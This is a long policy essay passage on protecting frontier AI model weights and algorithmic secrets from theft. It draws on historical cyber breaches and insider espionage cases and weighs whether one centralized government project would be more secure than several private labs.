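Google rebuilt the login system that the hackers had targeted. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that spares the user from logging in repeatedly. Google began recording most tokens in a database, so that a forged one would match no record. It also replaced its signing keys automatically and often, gave staff physical security keys, and stopped trusting computers just because they were on the company's network. No comparable theft from Google by foreign hackers has become public since, though one could have gone undetected. A better login system also does not stop employees who are entitled to log in from stealing information. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying the company's AI secrets.

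Microsoft did less to secure its systems, which led to a breach in 2023. A Chinese group that the company calls Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts. The group read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

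The State Department detected the breach before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," and saw signs of the breach on June 15 and 16. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license, which the Commerce Department had not bought. Commerce learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later and could not fully reconstruct what had happened.

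The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a large outage, and it had not yet automated the job. It investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and, nine months later, still did not know. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, then soon realized it had no evidence for it, but did not correct the statement until the following March, after repeated questions from the board.

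Google's investigators linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 attack, so Google and Microsoft probably faced the same adversary. The board found that Google and the other large cloud providers had fixed weaknesses that Microsoft had left in place. This is some of the best evidence that a company's choices greatly affect its security, whoever owns it. The evidence is limited because the board learned about the other providers' defenses largely from their own briefings, and because a spy who wants the State Department's email has to attack the company that hosts it, however its security compares with that of other providers.

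Microsoft suffered another break-in before the board had finished its review. Russian intelligence officers got in through an old test account in late November 2023 and read senior executives' email. Microsoft itself detected them roughly six weeks later, on January 12. In March it said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

The publicly known incidents at AI labs have been smaller. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker had taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, someone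 with far fewer resources than a state obtained some of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, or at least conversations about them.

In April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group used a contractor's access on the same day that Anthropic opened the model to selected partners. The previous month, a misconfigured website system had revealed the model's existence early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. There is no public sign that the group copied the model's weights, which would have been much more serious than getting answers from it. All three lapses were ordinary mistakes in managing access, which a lab should have stopped making well before it reaches SL5.

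### Defense contractors

The F-35 fighter is the usual example of a government secret that leaked from private companies. Jeffrey Ladish puts the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. He says Chinese hackers obtained the designs by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and moving from one to the next.

A later theft in Australia shows how easy the weakest supplier can be to breach. In July 2016 someone broke into an aerospace subcontractor with about 50 employees and a single IT person. The intruder took some 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35. Some of the firm's internet-facing systems still had their default passwords. The intruder remained in the firm's network for about four months before Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach from a partner organization and stepped in.

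The large contractors have done better at least once. In 2011 the group that had attacked Google stole secret keys from RSA, which made login devices for tens of millions of users. Hackers then used the stolen information to attack Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main builder. Lockheed said it caught them before they took any customer, program or employee data, but there is no independent confirmation of this.

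These companies were working under government contracts and security rules throughout, so the thefts are evidence against the Boeing and Lockheed arrangement that Aschenbrenner would accept. They are not clear evidence for or against state ownership. A government project would also have suppliers, and a frontier lab's suppliers already include cloud companies, chipmakers and data-labeling firms.

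### Break-ins through a supplier

The 2023 intrusion appears above under Microsoft, but the State Department lost the emails. Most of the agency cases have the same ambiguity. In all five, the intruder came in through something that a private company had supplied:

| Intrusion | Way in | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | A contractor's login | The intruder could not have logged in remotely |
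| SolarWinds, 2020 | A poisoned software update | Staff might still have installed it, but it could not have reported back |
| State and Commerce, 2023 | A stolen Microsoft signing key | The mail would not have been on a service that outsiders could reach |
| Treasury, 2024 | A stolen key to a support service | Nobody could have operated the workstations from outside |
| Nuclear security agency, 2025 | A flaw in Microsoft software | Hackers could not have reached the server over the internet |

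The government's total partly reflects its vendors' failures if it includes these breaches. Agencies share the blame, since they choose their vendors and OPM ignored its own rules. A government AI project would also be exposed to vendor failures, because it would depend on much the same commercial hardware and software as the private labs.

Government agencies can depend on a supplier even to learn whether they have been hacked. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that June 21, 2023 was the date the hackers got into its email, but logs the company provided later showed that they got in on June 6. Congress could require vendors to hand over such logs, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies include them in the basic price.

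Running one's own servers is not automatically safer. The 2025 flaw affected copies of SharePoint that customers hosted themselves, but not Microsoft's cloud version. An Energy Department spokesperson said the department suffered little partly because it relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Israel National News. However, attackers had used Microsoft's cloud to get in two years earlier.

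As the right-hand column suggests, an air gap would probably have defeated all five operations as the hackers carried them out. But the hackers would have tried something else, and most of these systems needed the internet to do their jobs. A company can disconnect a network as well as an agency can. As with RAND's inference centers, the difficulty is finding work that the organization is willing to do offline.

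### Why counting breaches settles little

Suppose an agency suffers ten intrusions, notices eight and reports all eight, while a company suffers twenty, notices ten and reports three. The public would know of eight breaches at the agency and three at the company, although the company suffered twice as many intrusions. There are reasons to think the real record is skewed in the same direction.

Agencies have stricter duties to disclose breaches than companies do. Once an agency concludes that it has had a major incident, it has seven days to tell Congress, and the loss of personal data on 100,000 people or more automatically counts as major. Treasury sent its letter only because of this rule. OpenAI, which was privately held, kept its 2023 intrusion quiet for over a year. Google was the only company hit by Operation Aurora that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. A securities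 rule adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident once they judge it material to investors, so Anthropic's stock market listing may make its future breaches more visible, which would look like a decline in its security even if its security had not changed.

Agencies' reports are patchy too. SC Magazine reported that 19 of the 24 large agencies GAO was examining did not classify SolarWinds as a major incident. Two of the 19 said they had found no compromise, and 16 gave no further explanation. If all nine agencies that the Russians breached were among the 24, at least four of them did not report a major incident.

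Breach records omit intrusions that victims never noticed. Ladish argues that most break-ins by states go undetected, because leaked NSA documents list many targets that have never been publicly identified as victims. That evidence concerns American operations and he gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how often Chinese operations go unnoticed. But several victims in the cases above learned of the breach from someone else, which suggests that others never learned of theirs. Records for recent years are also less complete because some intrusions take months to discover. An intruder who entered an agency in the summer of 2026 and went undetected for eleven months, as the OPM hacker did, would not be discovered until 2027.

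Agencies and companies also differ in their value as targets. Foreign intelligence services exist largely to learn what other governments are doing, so they try harder to read the State Department's mail than a retailer's. An agency could therefore have better defenses than most companies and still lose more data. For the same reason, a frontier lab's having few known breaches before 2026 is a poor guide to how it would fare once a leading state wanted its weights above everything else, and moving the weights to a federal building would not make them less attractive.

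A fair comparison would have the same attackers spend the same effort trying to steal the same thing from an agency and from a company, and would count their failures as well as their successes. Red teams could approximate this fairly closely. A team led by the NSA might spend eight months trying to copy a dummy weight file out of a frontier lab and another eight trying to copy it out of an Energy Department laboratory, and record how far it got and when anyone noticed. Nevo's proposed exercises would cover the attempt on the frontier lab. Someone outside both organizations, perhaps a congressional committee, would need to see the results.

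Independent investigations can also establish facts that a victim would rather not publish. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this when it investigated Microsoft, and its report is much more informative than the company's own statements. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

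### Classified networks

None of the five agency cases is known to have involved the theft of classified files. The OPM records were extremely sensitive but unclassified, and Treasury said the documents on its workstations were unclassified. Advocates of a government project can fairly say that they want frontier AI on systems like those that hold nuclear weapons designs, not on OPM's network.

Classified military networks have also been breached. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had planted the code, and that it spread undetected through both classified and unclassified networks. He called it the worst breach of American military computers up to that time. According to press accounts, NSA analysts discovered the breach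 in October 2008, after they saw the code trying to contact its makers from inside a classified network. The cleanup took about 14 months.

Lynn did not say whether any secrets got out. To get files out of a network with no outside connection, the code would have had to copy them to another flash drive that was then plugged into a computer on the internet. That is slow and unreliable, so the air gap may have prevented a theft even though it did not prevent the infection.

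The NSA has also had its hacking tools stolen. The public learned of the theft in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, so the group may have had them for about three years. A later release included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. North Korean hackers used it in May 2017 in an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and Russian hackers used it the next month in an attack that cost companies billions of dollars.

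The government has never explained publicly how the tools got out. An employee may have taken them, or hackers may have found them on an outside server that an NSA operator was using for an attack. A hacking tool has to leave the classified building to be useful, and each use gives an enemy a chance to capture it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools months before the Shadow Brokers released any, perhaps after copying them from an attack on Chinese computers. A government would likewise have a better chance of protecting an AI model kept in one sealed building than one installed on ships, at foreign bases or in allied countries.

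The agency that Aschenbrenner cites for its knowledge of how states attack therefore failed to protect some of its own most dangerous files. This failure does not show that a private lab would have done better, because no private lab has faced the same attention for as long.

Insiders also took large collections of classified files in the same decade, including Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013. Nobody outside government can tell how many other failures there were, because officials classify the details of most breaches of classified systems and foreign services don't publicize their successes. Some officials who have seen more of the evidence do consider classified systems much more secure than ordinary ones. In 2013 Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon, told the Senate that he was confident about the protection of classified material on the F-35 but not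 at all confident about the unclassified information. Kendall was responsible for the program and so had some reason to be reassuring, although his admission about the unclassified data was not reassuring.

The public cases support the limited claim that physically separating classified networks makes remote theft much harder and forces thieves to rely more on people with access and on objects that people carry. This is a reason to isolate frontier AI, whether the government or a cleared contractor runs the classified network. The cases provide little evidence about how well such a network would stay secure while hosting frontier research. Most classified networks hold documents for cleared readers, whereas a frontier lab brings in huge amounts of outside data and runs new code every day. Under the draft SL5 Standard, staff would move data between sealed buildings on encrypted drives. Encryption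 protects the data if someone loses a drive, but it does not stop the drive from carrying an infected file inside, which is how the 2008 infection began.

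## Leaks and espionage by people with security clearances

An air gap doesn't stop an insider from carrying secrets out, just as it didn't stop someone from carrying in the infected flash drive in 2008. Governments rely mainly on vetting to keep untrustworthy people out, and on classification rules that limit what those who pass may see and penalize unauthorized sharing. Neither kept Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project, which advocates of a government AI project often cite as a precedent.

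### Spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, began passing atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos as part of the British delegation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test. He returned to Britain in 1946 and passed on information about the hydrogen bomb.

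Before Fuchs joined the project, British security officers had a 1934 report from the German consul in Bristol that correctly identified him as a communist. They gave it little weight because it came from Nazi authorities, and they cleared him more than once, partly because the project needed physicists. The Americans relied on Britain's clearances.

Vetters had even less evidence about Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. At 19 he volunteered to help the Soviets and told them about implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says Hall sent secrets from Los Alamos before Fuchs did, so Soviet scientists could later check the two men's reports against each other.

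Fuchs had been spying for eight years when American codebreakers deciphered a wartime Soviet cable that pointed to him. It was the security agencies' first lead, according to The New York Review of Books. He confessed in early 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, since a trial might have revealed the codebreaking. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the cables, as Sarah Pruitt recounts for History.com.

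Most estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet bomb program fall between six months and two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives that range for Fuchs alone. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet program, thought they saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had reason to play down the spies' help, and the retired Soviet intelligence officers who later claimed credit for the bomb had reason to exaggerate it. All these figures are guesses about how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved the problems on their own.

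History Today considers what the Soviets gained from atomic espionage insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in AI might decide a war, so he could not dismiss a similar gain there. Flerov also pointed out that the Soviets still had to make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. Similarly, a rival that stole algorithmic secrets rather than weights would still have to train its own models.

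### Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira

The best-known American cases since 2010 are leaks, in which an insider gives secrets to the public or to friends instead of selling them to a foreign state.

Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad. Her job gave her access to a Secret-level network shared by the Pentagon and the State Department, and in early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 files. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which had nothing to do with the war she was analyzing. She worked in a secure facility (a SCIF), but analysts there could burn discs and nobody checked what they took out. Her superiors doubted her emotional stability but left her clearance in place. The Army found out because she confided online in a former hacker, who reported her.

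Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii while working for outside contractors. Administrators need broad access to keep systems running, and he used his to copy files. Officials have estimated that he copied as many as 1.5 million, but they have never been certain. The NSA had software to detect such copying but reportedly had not installed the latest version in Hawaii. Snowden took medical leave, flew to Hong Kong and gave files to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013. He named himself as the source within days. The NSA then began requiring two administrators to be present for some sensitive work.

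Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA and was an administrator on the isolated network where his unit built them. The agency took away some of his privileges after he fell out with a colleague, but he restored them and in April 2016 copied the unit's backups. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the CIA did not monitor what users did on that network. It learned of the theft eleven months later, when WikiLeaks started publishing the files. According to the CIA's own review, the agency might still not have known if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept quiet.

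Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit. The job gave him Top Secret access but did not require him to read the intelligence reports on the system. He shared these reports with friends on Discord, a chat service, for more than a year. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but had not properly reported him. Investigators identified him in April 2023, after the documents had spread to larger websites and reached the press.

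All four held clearances and had passed background investigations. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira also maintained computer systems as part of their jobs. A frontier lab could share its best methods with only fifty researchers and still expose those methods to everyone who maintains its servers and backups.

### A paid spy

A leak usually becomes known when someone publishes the files, but a paid spy needs the theft to stay secret. Aldrich Ames worked in Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA and began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, when he was in debt. He betrayed most of the agency's important Soviet sources, and at least ten of them were executed. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, counts him among only four Americans who made at least $1 million from espionage after 1947.

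Ames spied for nearly nine years and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His colleagues knew that he drank heavily and had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary. Investigators finally compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Either a leaker or a spy could badly harm a frontier lab. If a leaker published the lab's model weights, every rival would have them, but the lab would know about the leak. A spy like Aldrich Ames could give one rival each new method as the lab developed it, while the lab still assumed it had a lead.

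### What studies of offenders find

In a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research center, Herbig examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Money was the main motive for 63 percent of those who started in the 1980s, but for only 37 percent of those who started in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, rose from 18 to 35 percent. Part of the shift comes from the study's broader definition of espionage for recent cases, which includes more leaks and export violations. Among recent offenders whose payment is known, 68 percent received nothing. Checks on bank records might have exposed the CIA officer Aldrich Ames much earlier, but they would reveal little about someone who spies without pay.

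Vetting before hiring also cannot detect a decision to leak or spy that someone makes later. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material and noted that people rarely join an organization intending to harm it. In Herbig's study, about half of those who began spying in 1990 or later were at least 40. This suggests that many had been working for years before they began, though age is only a rough guide to time in a job.

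Herbig also found that long spying careers had become less common. Of those who started before 1980, 37 percent spied for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who started in 1990 or later. Better counterintelligence may partly explain the decline. But the study ended in 2015, so it could not count anyone who started in 2012 as a five-year spy, and some long-running spies from the later period may still be undiscovered.

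The government now tries to catch people who change after they are hired by using continuous vetting, which runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records between full investigations. Agencies also monitor what employees do on their computers. Jaros and colleagues found that this monitoring helps the Defense Department track electronic files but leaves a gap when people physically remove them. Offenders most often carried the material out of a secure building, usually in something ordinary like a briefcase. Brian Regan, whom the FBI arrested in 2001, took out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag.

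An AI lab could close some of this gap by disabling ports and searching bags, but searches cannot find a method that someone has memorized. Memory accounted for 14 percent of the known ways that Herbig's most recent group stored information for delivery.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that computer monitoring doesn't detect. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 78 percent of offenders showed at least one warning sign, and nearly a quarter talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. The 78 percent figure is of limited use because the signs include stressful life events and the study had no comparison group of loyal employees. If most loyal employees also showed one of these signs over a career, a security office would have far too many people to investigate. Telling a friend about stolen secrets is rarer and more informative, but it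 helps only if the friend reports it.

### Polygraphs

Some intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen employees. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council called the scientific evidence "scanty and scientifically weak." Polygraphs do better in investigations of a specific event, such as a known theft, where they can distinguish lies from truth well above chance. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), they are too inaccurate to find spies among employees in general.

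Polygraph screening is difficult because spies are rare. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 includes 10 spies, and a polygraph flags 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of everyone else. It would flag 8 spies and about 1,600 loyal employees. Managers could investigate everyone flagged, which would be slow and expensive, or stall their careers. The National Research Council warns about both. Managers could also make the test less sensitive, but then more spies would pass.

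Foreign intelligence services can prepare their agents for polygraphs. According to Herbig, Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985, and she sent Cuba reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency for 17 years. A polygraph may still deter some people or get them to confess, but a lab should not treat a pass as evidence of loyalty.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved someone without a security clearance. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors eventually alleged he took more than 1,000 files.

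While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that when he was in China, he had an intern scan his badge at Google so that he would seem to be in the office. According to the indictment, Google noticed a smaller set of uploads in early December 2023, questioned him, and accepted his promise that he had deleted them. It found the main set about four weeks later, after learning that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. This was about 19 months after the first upload.

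Ordinary monitoring at Google, a rich and technically skilled company, missed Ding's fairly simple theft for a long time. Ames and Fuchs went undetected for much longer, so Ding's case does not show that Google is worse than an intelligence agency at detecting insiders.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved either. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret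 theft*). In October the government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison. His case and Ding's differ too much for a clean comparison, but an employee weighing the risks would probably be more afraid to steal classified files than to do what Ding did.

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defense, but if their description is accurate, many other people had the same opportunity to take documents from Google.

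### Leaks that never happened

Defenders of vetting argue that the Snowden and Ames cases don't prove it ineffective, because its successes go unseen. Nobody writes a news story about an applicant who would have become a spy but failed the background check, or about an analyst who thought of selling secrets but was too frightened to try.

This is a good reason not to judge vetting by its famous failures, but it doesn't show how many betrayals vetting prevents. The public record also leaves out undetected spies.

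Some prevented espionage is recorded. Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 54 were intercepted before they passed anything on. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* describes an earlier government database with a similar share, 26 percent of 148 cases up to 1998. Many of these people had clearances, so vetting had already missed them. The FBI often caught them by watching foreign embassies or posing as buyers, which is evidence for the value of counterintelligence rather than vetting.

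### Better vetting or fewer people

A simple calculation helps compare vetting with limits on access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying it in any given year. If 3,000 people know the secret for three years, the chance of at least one betrayal is 1 − 0.9999^9,000, or about 59 percent. With 300 people, the chance is about 9 percent.

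Nobody knows what rate of leaks and espionage to expect at an AI lab, and rates based on historical cases vary widely. In Herbig's study, 37 people whose offenses began in 1990 or later held clearances at the time. With a cleared population of very roughly four million, that is about one known offender per 3 million cleared people per year. This rate is surely too low for frontier AI, because it leaves out undetected spies and because most cleared people know little that a foreign state badly wants.

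Los Alamos had a much higher rate. It had at least three Soviet spies: Fuchs, Hall and David Greenglass, a machinist. If about 3,000 people had useful access for two years, which is my guess, the rate was 1 in 2,000 a year. Los Alamos is an extreme example, but it is also the closest precedent for a project that a rival state considers its top target.

| Chance of betrayal per person per year | 3,000 people for three years | 300 people for three years |
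|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 99% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59% | 9% |
| 1 in 3 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |

In this calculation, making people ten times more trustworthy reduces the risk by almost exactly as much as having a tenth as many people. In practice, limiting access is more dependable, because a lab can count who has access and remove people who don't need it. To match a tenfold cut in access through vetting, the lab would have to screen out nine of every ten people who would later betray it, and no evidence on background checks or polygraphs suggests that anyone can do that.

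The two headcounts roughly match the size of the labs in 2024, as Aschenbrenner describes them, and the size of the core team he wants. A private lab could make the same reduction without a government project if its executives were willing to withhold sensitive information from most of their staff.

The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that the rate stays the same as the group shrinks. That is plausible for volunteers, who made up 59 percent of Herbig's most recent group. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted the secret could concentrate on the people who still had it. Suppose that about 40 percent of the original risk came from recruitment, and that recruiters had as much success with 300 people as with 3,000. The chance of a betrayal would fall from 59 percent to about 34 percent, rather than to 9 percent.

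When a project lets fewer people in, those who keep access tend to know the most. A smaller Los Alamos might have managed without Hall or Greenglass, but it would probably have kept Fuchs, one of its best theorists.

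## Whether one project is easier to defend than several

The simplest security argument for centralization is that it gives attackers fewer targets. If three labs each limit their best methods to 300 people, a foreign intelligence service still has 900 people it could try to recruit. It could also break into any of three networks or go through any of three sets of suppliers.

### What a merger does to the attack surface

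Hadshar and Davidson oppose centralization mainly because it concentrates power, but in their note for Forethought they agree that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any of the labs it replaced, and would probably get the government's best protection. All else being equal, they expect one project to be more secure.

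They doubt that all else would be equal. The number of security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of people and buildings grows with total size. In a discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, Davidson and Hadshar give an example in which the government merges three labs of 100 employees each to beat China, and adds so much money that the new project employs 1,000 people. A spy could then approach 1,000 people instead of 300.

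Caleb Parikh, a commenter, thought the fair comparison was between one project and several labs with the same total resources. One project should then have less to defend. For example, its engineers would have to check one set of software libraries (ready-made code that other programs use) instead of three somewhat different sets.

Headcount is a poor measure of exposure. A project with 1,000 employees, 200 of whom know the best methods, may be easier to defend than three labs where all 300 employees know them. Aschenbrenner wants to spend trillions on chips and power but keep the core team to a few hundred people. Parikh is right about the effect of merging by itself, but a government might also limit who knows the best methods when it merges the labs.

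One project might also need many buildings. The draft SL5 Standard confines each weight enclave to a single building, so a project that ran its best model in ten buildings would have ten enclaves to guard.

### Earlier and heavier attacks

Hadshar and Davidson also think a merger might prompt China to attack harder, and to start before the new project had finished its defenses. They conclude that the weights would be harder to steal but that China would want them more, and they can't tell which effect would be larger.

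Another commenter replied that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing no matter who builds it, so if a merged project guards the model better, the risk of theft falls. The project might build the model sooner, but the commenter treated that as a separate drawback. The authors answered that the merger itself would affect China's thinking. If the United States put everything into one project, China might decide that AI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. It would then try harder to steal the model than if private companies had the same one.

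This effect depends on how hard China is already trying, because an intelligence service working at full capacity can't do much more. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the all-out effort had not begun. Chinese labs do have a motive to want stolen weights. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Stolen weights would spare him the training, but his shortage is weak evidence of what China's spies are doing.

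Parikh doubted that early attacks would do much harm, because a stolen model is of limited use to a rival until models are dangerous or can automate AI research. That argument has since weakened. By July 2026, according to Transformer, OpenAI was planning to run an automated research "intern" before the end of the year.

### The chance that at least one lab loses its weights

Suppose three labs are equally advanced, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen over the next three years. The chance that all three keep their weights secure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 49 percent. If a thief needs only one of the models, a single project is safer as long as its own risk over the same period is below about 49 percent.

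The 20 percent figure is invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft to base an estimate on, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the likelihood of weight theft as an open research question.

On these figures, a single project could face much heavier attacks and still be safer than separate labs. If it were no better guarded than one of the labs, and heavier attacks doubled its risk, the risk would be 40 percent. If better protection first cut the risk to 10 percent, heavier attacks would have to multiply it almost fivefold to make the merger a mistake.

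Aaron Scher made a similar calculation in the LessWrong discussion, also with invented numbers. He gave a single project a 50 percent chance of being hacked. A thief who had to divide the same effort among three labs might have only a 33 percent chance of hacking each one, but would still have a 70 percent chance of hacking at least one. For the three labs to be as safe as the single project, dividing the effort would have to lower the chance of a hack at each lab to about 21 percent.

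Merging six labs into two would probably bring most of the security benefit of merging them into one. If each lab has a 20 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 74 percent with six labs, 36 percent with two and 20 percent with one. Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better overall than either one or six, though he was weighing more than security.

### Shared flaws

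A single flaw could expose all the AI labs, because they buy similar chips, rent computers from some of the same cloud companies and run much of the same software. In the SolarWinds attack, one compromised software update let Russian spies into nine US federal agencies.

The table keeps each lab's total risk at 20 percent but changes how much of it comes from flaws that all three labs share.

| Chance that a shared flaw exposes all three labs | Chance that a lab's own flaws expose it | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights |
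|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 11% | 37% |
| 15% | 6% | 29% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

In the bottom row, a thief who can rob one lab can rob all three, so merging them helps only if the merged project is more secure than the labs were. The real situation is probably somewhere between the top and bottom rows, since the contrast between Google's and Microsoft's defenses suggests that security can differ a good deal among competitors in the same business.

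Government red teams could estimate how many weaknesses the labs share by breaking into one lab, trying the same methods on the others, and recording how many work.

A security mandate could make the labs more alike, since they would all follow one standard and might all buy the same approved hardware. If they did, a flaw in that hardware would expose every lab at once. The mandate is still worth imposing if it lowers each lab's risk.

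### What a single theft would take

The calculation so far assumes that only the first theft matters. That is reasonable for weights, since a thief who has one frontier model gains much less from a second one that is about as good. It is less reasonable for algorithmic secrets, because each lab may have found methods that the others haven't. A merged project would bring these methods together, and one well-placed spy might be able to steal them all.

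Suppose all three labs know half of the valuable methods, and the other half is divided equally among them. While the labs are separate, a thief has a 49 percent chance of getting the common half and a 20 percent chance of getting each lab's own share. On average, the thief gets about 34 percent of the total (half of 49 plus half of 20). If a theft from the merged project would take everything, the merger reduces the average loss only if the project's risk of theft is below 34 percent. If the labs had no methods in common, the threshold would be 20 percent.

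A merged project could use compartmentation to stop researchers from each former lab from seeing the other labs' methods. But then they couldn't combine those methods, and combining them is one of the main attractions of a merger.

A single project would be more likely to lose everything at once if all its teams used the same systems. One flaw in a shared login system, or one corrupt administrator, could expose every team's work. Separate labs with different systems would limit that damage.

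The historical record doesn't favor either arrangement. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* cites two examples to show how hard information security is. One is the theft of clearance files from a single agency, the Office of Personnel Management, and the other is the widespread penetration of American critical infrastructure, which is run by many separate operators.

### The risk during the merger

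A merger would also give thieves new openings while it was under way. The labs would have to copy weights and code to new systems, connect networks that different teams had built, and issue thousands of new accounts. Guards and administrators wouldn't yet know what normal activity looked like, which would make a thief harder to notice. The old sites would probably have to keep running until the new data centers were ready.

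The three independent labs in the example have a combined risk of 20 percent a year, or 49 percent over three years. Suppose merging them takes a year, the risk during that year is 35 percent, and the merged project then has a risk of 5 percent a year.

| Chance of a theft by the end of | Three separate labs | Merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 35% |
| Year 2 | 36% | 38% |
| Year 3 | 49% | 41% |

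The merged project is much more secure from the second year on, but it takes until the third year to make up for the dangerous first. The government would therefore do better to protect the labs where they are if the models most worth stealing will exist within two years, but the merger looks much better if those models are five years away. The government could reduce the danger by finishing the secure site before moving anything into it, but it would still need to protect the labs in the meantime.

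### The weakest of several labs

Scher mainly argues that companies differ in how much they care about security, and thieves can choose the most careless. Suppose two labs each have a 10 percent risk of theft and the third has a 40 percent risk. The average is still 20 percent, and the chance of at least one theft is 51 percent. A thief who knew which lab was weakest could improve the odds further by concentrating on it.

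In this example, bringing the weak lab up to the standard of the other two would cut the chance of a theft from 51 to 27 percent. The government could do that with a security mandate, without merging the labs.

Hadshar and Davidson rely on this kind of solution. When a commenter objected that several labs are only as secure as the weakest, one of them replied that several labs don't have to be as secure as a single project, as long as each is secure enough. They expected the government to be able to bring two to five projects to SL4 and maybe SL5, but didn't explain why. Hadshar and Davidson also concede in a footnote that strict security standards might be hard to audit.

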